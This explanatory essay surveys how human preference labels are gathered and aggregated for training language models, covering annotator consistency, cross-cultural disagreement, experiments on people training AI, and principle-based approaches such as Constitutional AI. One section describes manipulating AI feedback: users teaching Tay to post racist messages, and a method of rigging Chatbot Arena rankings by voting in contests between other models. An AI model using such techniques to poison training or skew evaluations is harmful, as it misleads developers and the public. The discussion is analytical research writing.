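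Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, the verdict changed on 17 when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two results together. Removing the less consistent half would change 17 verdicts, or 11%. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of that, not by the 13 points claimed for filtering.

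An 11% change is still substantial, but PluriHarms uses prompts chosen to divide people, and removing any half of the annotators would reverse some close votes on such prompts. The measure could also penalise people for paying attention to details. Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 20 and a request to stalk a person at 90 has a high variance within the privacy theme, but might give exactly the same ratings next year. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would produce a better reward model.

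Answers from annotators with no view affect some aggregation rules more than others. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer response A and the rest have no view and pick at random between A and B. A then gets 90% of the labels. With enough annotators, majority rule still chooses A, but a random dictatorship chooses B 10% of the time, although nobody prefers it. Checking whether a minority really exists is therefore most important when using methods that give minorities influence.

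Developers can check this fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250. Developers could then identify people who answer at random, but not people who understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently. Clearer instructions may remove their disagreement, so giving each proportional influence would be the wrong remedy.

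### How much people disagree, and about what

Some disagreement remains after any such check. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models. The researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, and left the rest open. The topics people chose varied with who they were. Women and non-binary participants were more likely than men to bring up gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and people over 55 asked more about elections and travel than people under 25 did. This is good evidence that people want to talk about different things. But participants wrote their own prompts, so they seldom judged the same response, which makes PRISM weaker evidence of how often they would disagree about a particular answer.

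*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses. The researchers paid particular attention to two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional versus secular values, and concern with economic and physical security versus concern with self-expression.

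Developers usually ask annotators to compare several responses from the same model. If those responses all express the same values, choosing between them can't show that an annotator holds different values, however many annotators take part. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted a model to write sets of contrasting responses, and found that training methods learned people's differing preferences much better from these sets. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

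Wojtowicz and colleagues found an average majority margin on Community Alignment that corresponds to an 80 to 20 split. So people agree more often than not, even about responses written to differ, but one person in five is a large minority to overrule routinely.

National or global averages can hide who is in that minority. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts a 50/50 split overall, so a developer who checks it only against the whole population would not notice the error.

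### When people know that they are training an AI

The theory of strategic voting predicts that people will misreport their views if they can gain from it. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis have run the main experiments on whether people answer differently when an AI learns from their answers. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything.

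In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told about half that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. This group rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. In a second experiment, people training an AI that only others would meet also rejected more unfair offers.

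The paper describes this as a willingness to sacrifice earnings for fairness, but participants gave up very little. They received 5% of what they had won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same effect in five experiments, each with 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The effect persisted when the researchers removed the webcam icon. Government Technology reports that people who came back two or three days later still played the same way, although they knew they were no longer training anything.

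The participants played differently than they otherwise would have, but they may not have been misreporting. A person who accepts $2 for themselves but rejects it when an AI is learning from their choices may be honestly reporting both what they will put up with and what they want the AI to learn. The second answer may be more useful to a developer who wants to know how an AI should behave.

Later experiments by the same team, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), gave people a better chance to profit. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. The selfish strategy was to accept unfair offers, which paid immediately and also taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. They changed their answers because an AI was learning from them, but not in the way that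 would have earned them more money.

Economists have found less generous behaviour in dictator games, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, in *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and intergenerational responsibility*, found that people whose choices trained an algorithm for future participants became more generous only if the algorithm might later harm them too. In a further experiment, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's choices counted in training. People whose choices counted for less chose more selfishly, which the researchers attribute to a weaker sense of responsibility. In theory, it is reassuring that a single annotator in a large pool has little to gain by lying, but this result suggests that the annotator may also feel little reason to answer with care.

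Whether people read about the training also matters. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let participants consent to AI training and choose whether to read how it would use their data. Most consented without reading and behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may already have differed from the others. Either way, a dataset can mix answers from both groups, and those answers look identical.

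None of these experiments involved judging a language model's responses, and the participants were not professional annotators. No published experiment appears to have tested whether RLHF annotators misreport their preferences to steer a model. The nearest evidence comes from studies cited by Hao and Duan. In these studies, many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied on screening questions about their experience or the devices they owned to get better-paid work. They had no apparent interest in how an AI would turn out.

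### Attempts to sway public votes and feedback

The clearest cases of deliberate manipulation come from systems open to the public. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The users didn't need to know anything about aggregation rules, because Tay had almost no defence against a coordinated group.

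Chatbot Arena is a more attractive target, because its visitors' votes rank competing models and a high rank is good publicity. It has over 190 models, so only about 1% of votes involve any given one, and someone trying to promote a model could wait a long time for it to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes how to get round this by also rigging votes between other models, which can change the promoted model's rank because the site's ratings depend on all the votes together. If a rival is just ahead, voting against it in every contest helps the promoted model overtake it. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank. Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of dependence on other alternatives.

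This was a simulation, and real attacks are harder to document. One anonymous forum user claimed to have moved the rankings with automated votes and made thousands of dollars on betting markets by predicting which model would lead. The site's operators replied that their defences filter out such votes, and no public evidence shows who was right.

Companies can also influence the rankings without casting false votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues audited 2 million contests between 243 models. TheSequence's *The Leaderboard Illusion* summarises their finding that a few large developers could test models privately and withdraw poor scores. Publishing only the best of many versions raises a company's apparent score even if every voter is honest. A strategyproof voting rule doesn't prevent this, because the companies, not the voters, are behaving strategically.

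### Why a developer should listen to annotators at all

Whether any of this is a fault in the data depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have. They may extend the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct, as a legislature's vote does. Each role calls for different choices in training.

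| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who judge as the developer would | Experts on facts, or a representative sample for community views | A random or representative sample |
| A suitable question | Which response best fits company policy? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
| How to check labels | Compare them with the developer's own | For facts, see whether annotators agree | Agreement is not expected |
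| How to combine them | Majority, treating dissent as noise | Majority for facts, percentages for community views | By a rule that is fair to those affected |

The same person can honestly answer the three questions in the table differently. Someone may think a joke breaks company policy, that most people would laugh at it, and that a chatbot should be free to tell it. If a dataset mixed answers to different questions, it would show disagreement that researchers couldn't interpret with any aggregation rule. The ultimatum experiments suggest that people may also switch from one question to another when they learn how their answers will be used.

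A majority means something different for facts than for community views. If three annotators are each right about a fact 70% of the time, independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with eleven annotators it is right 92% of the time, so it makes sense to reduce their labels to a single verdict. But if the question is what the community finds offensive, and 70% of people object to something, the answer is 70%, and a bare "yes" omits most of that information.

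Coyne's categories also help to sort the methods in this field. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, which fits extension. Hao and Duan's scheme, which gives more weight to accurate annotators, treats labels as evidence. Random dictatorship and the proportional methods make most sense if annotators have authority, since they give annotators influence whether or not their labels are right. Much of the concern with strategyproofness also makes most sense under authority, since a developer who only wants annotators to extend its own judgment can overrule a label it thinks is wrong.

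Authority is also the hardest role to justify. Coyne thinks that a single annotator has no authority, and that a group gains it only if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Most annotators are contractors who passed a screening test, so they would fail the first condition. One objection is that annotators work for the developer, which writes the questions and chooses the aggregation rule. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison works only if the developer doesn't interfere either, because annotators are only advisers if it can quietly discard labels it dislikes.

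Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. For example, experts could judge whether medical advice is accurate, while a representative panel decides how frankly a chatbot should discuss sex. But someone has to decide which questions are matters of fact, and people disagree about that too.

### Should preferences be the target?

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to aggregating preferences, however carefully a developer collects them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. A preference for one response over another leaves out the reasons, and two people can make the same choice for reasons that would lead them to choose differently in another case. People may also hold values that they cannot weigh against each other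 on a single scale. Someone torn between a blunt answer and a kind one may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good, but a forced choice still records one as preferred, and a utility function still scores both on the same scale.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. We don't judge doctors or teachers by whether their patients or pupils like every remark, and a general-purpose assistant could likewise have duties that its users' momentary preferences don't override. Different systems could follow different standards, so society would not need to merge everyone's values into one objective.

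Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reach a related position in *A Matter of Principle?* They think that aligning AI with its users' intentions, or asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. They argue that neither approach justifies the system's conduct to everyone it affects. They suggest that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process that people with different beliefs could accept. The aim is then to treat people's claims fairly. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a damaging rumour about a neighbour. The neighbour supplies no labels and never uses the chatbot, but has a claim against it. A method that aggregates only the preferences of users or annotators would miss that claim.

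Supporters of aggregation can answer that if stakeholders negotiate a standard and still disagree at the end, they need a way to decide, and any such procedure is an aggregation rule with the familiar problems. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the axioms of social choice give developers a vocabulary for specifying and auditing the aggregation that training already involves. Wu and Bodhwani criticize merging preferences into a single target but accept that it can be useful when a system has to choose an action.

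These replies do not fully answer the objection, because they show that a fair process needs a voting rule somewhere, but not that people should vote on pairs of chatbot responses. People could instead vote on principles after hearing one another's reasons, and exclude options that violate somebody's rights before any vote. But principles are vague. Two people may both endorse "respect privacy" and then disagree about nearly every case, which comparisons of actual responses would have revealed. Somebody also has to interpret the principles, and AI models increasingly do this.

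### Written principles in place of pooled labels

Leading developers have moved some way in this direction. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a model's judgments based on a short list of principles. The model first criticised and revised its own responses. Then, for each comparison, it was given one principle drawn at random and judged which response satisfied it better. These labels and human judgments of helpfulness were used to train a preference model. The procedure resembles picking one voter at random to decide each label, with principles in place of voters. Anthropic has published versions of its constitution for the Claude models since 2023.

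OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, including what to do when instructions conflict. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes teaching OpenAI's models the text of safety policies and training them to reason about those policies before they answer. No one had to write or label the example answers. Neither company has given up human feedback, and neither says publicly how much weight it gives that feedback relative to its written principles. But on contested questions of safety, whoever writes the principles now decides much of what pooled labels might have decided.

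Both companies have experimented with letting the public contribute. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, to help write a constitution. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

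The organisers did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement received a score:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose one group has 80% of the participants. If everyone in that group and 60% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 92% support overall but scores 0.60 (1.00 × 0.60). A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. Like Nash welfare, the product favours proposals that neither group dislikes, however small one of the groups is. The method dropped statements that divided the groups, so it found common ground but left the disagreements unresolved.

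About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained a model on each constitution, and the two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. People who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. The two models reflected similar political views. The researchers had removed irrelevant and hateful statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training, so they also helped decide the public constitution's final principles.

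For *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to difficult prompts and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those a model produced by applying the Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the document. Its staff adopted some of these changes and postponed or rejected others. No voting rule bound the company, so in Coyne's terms, participants provided evidence about public opinion and OpenAI kept the authority. The company reported its edits to the text but did not compare models trained with and without them.
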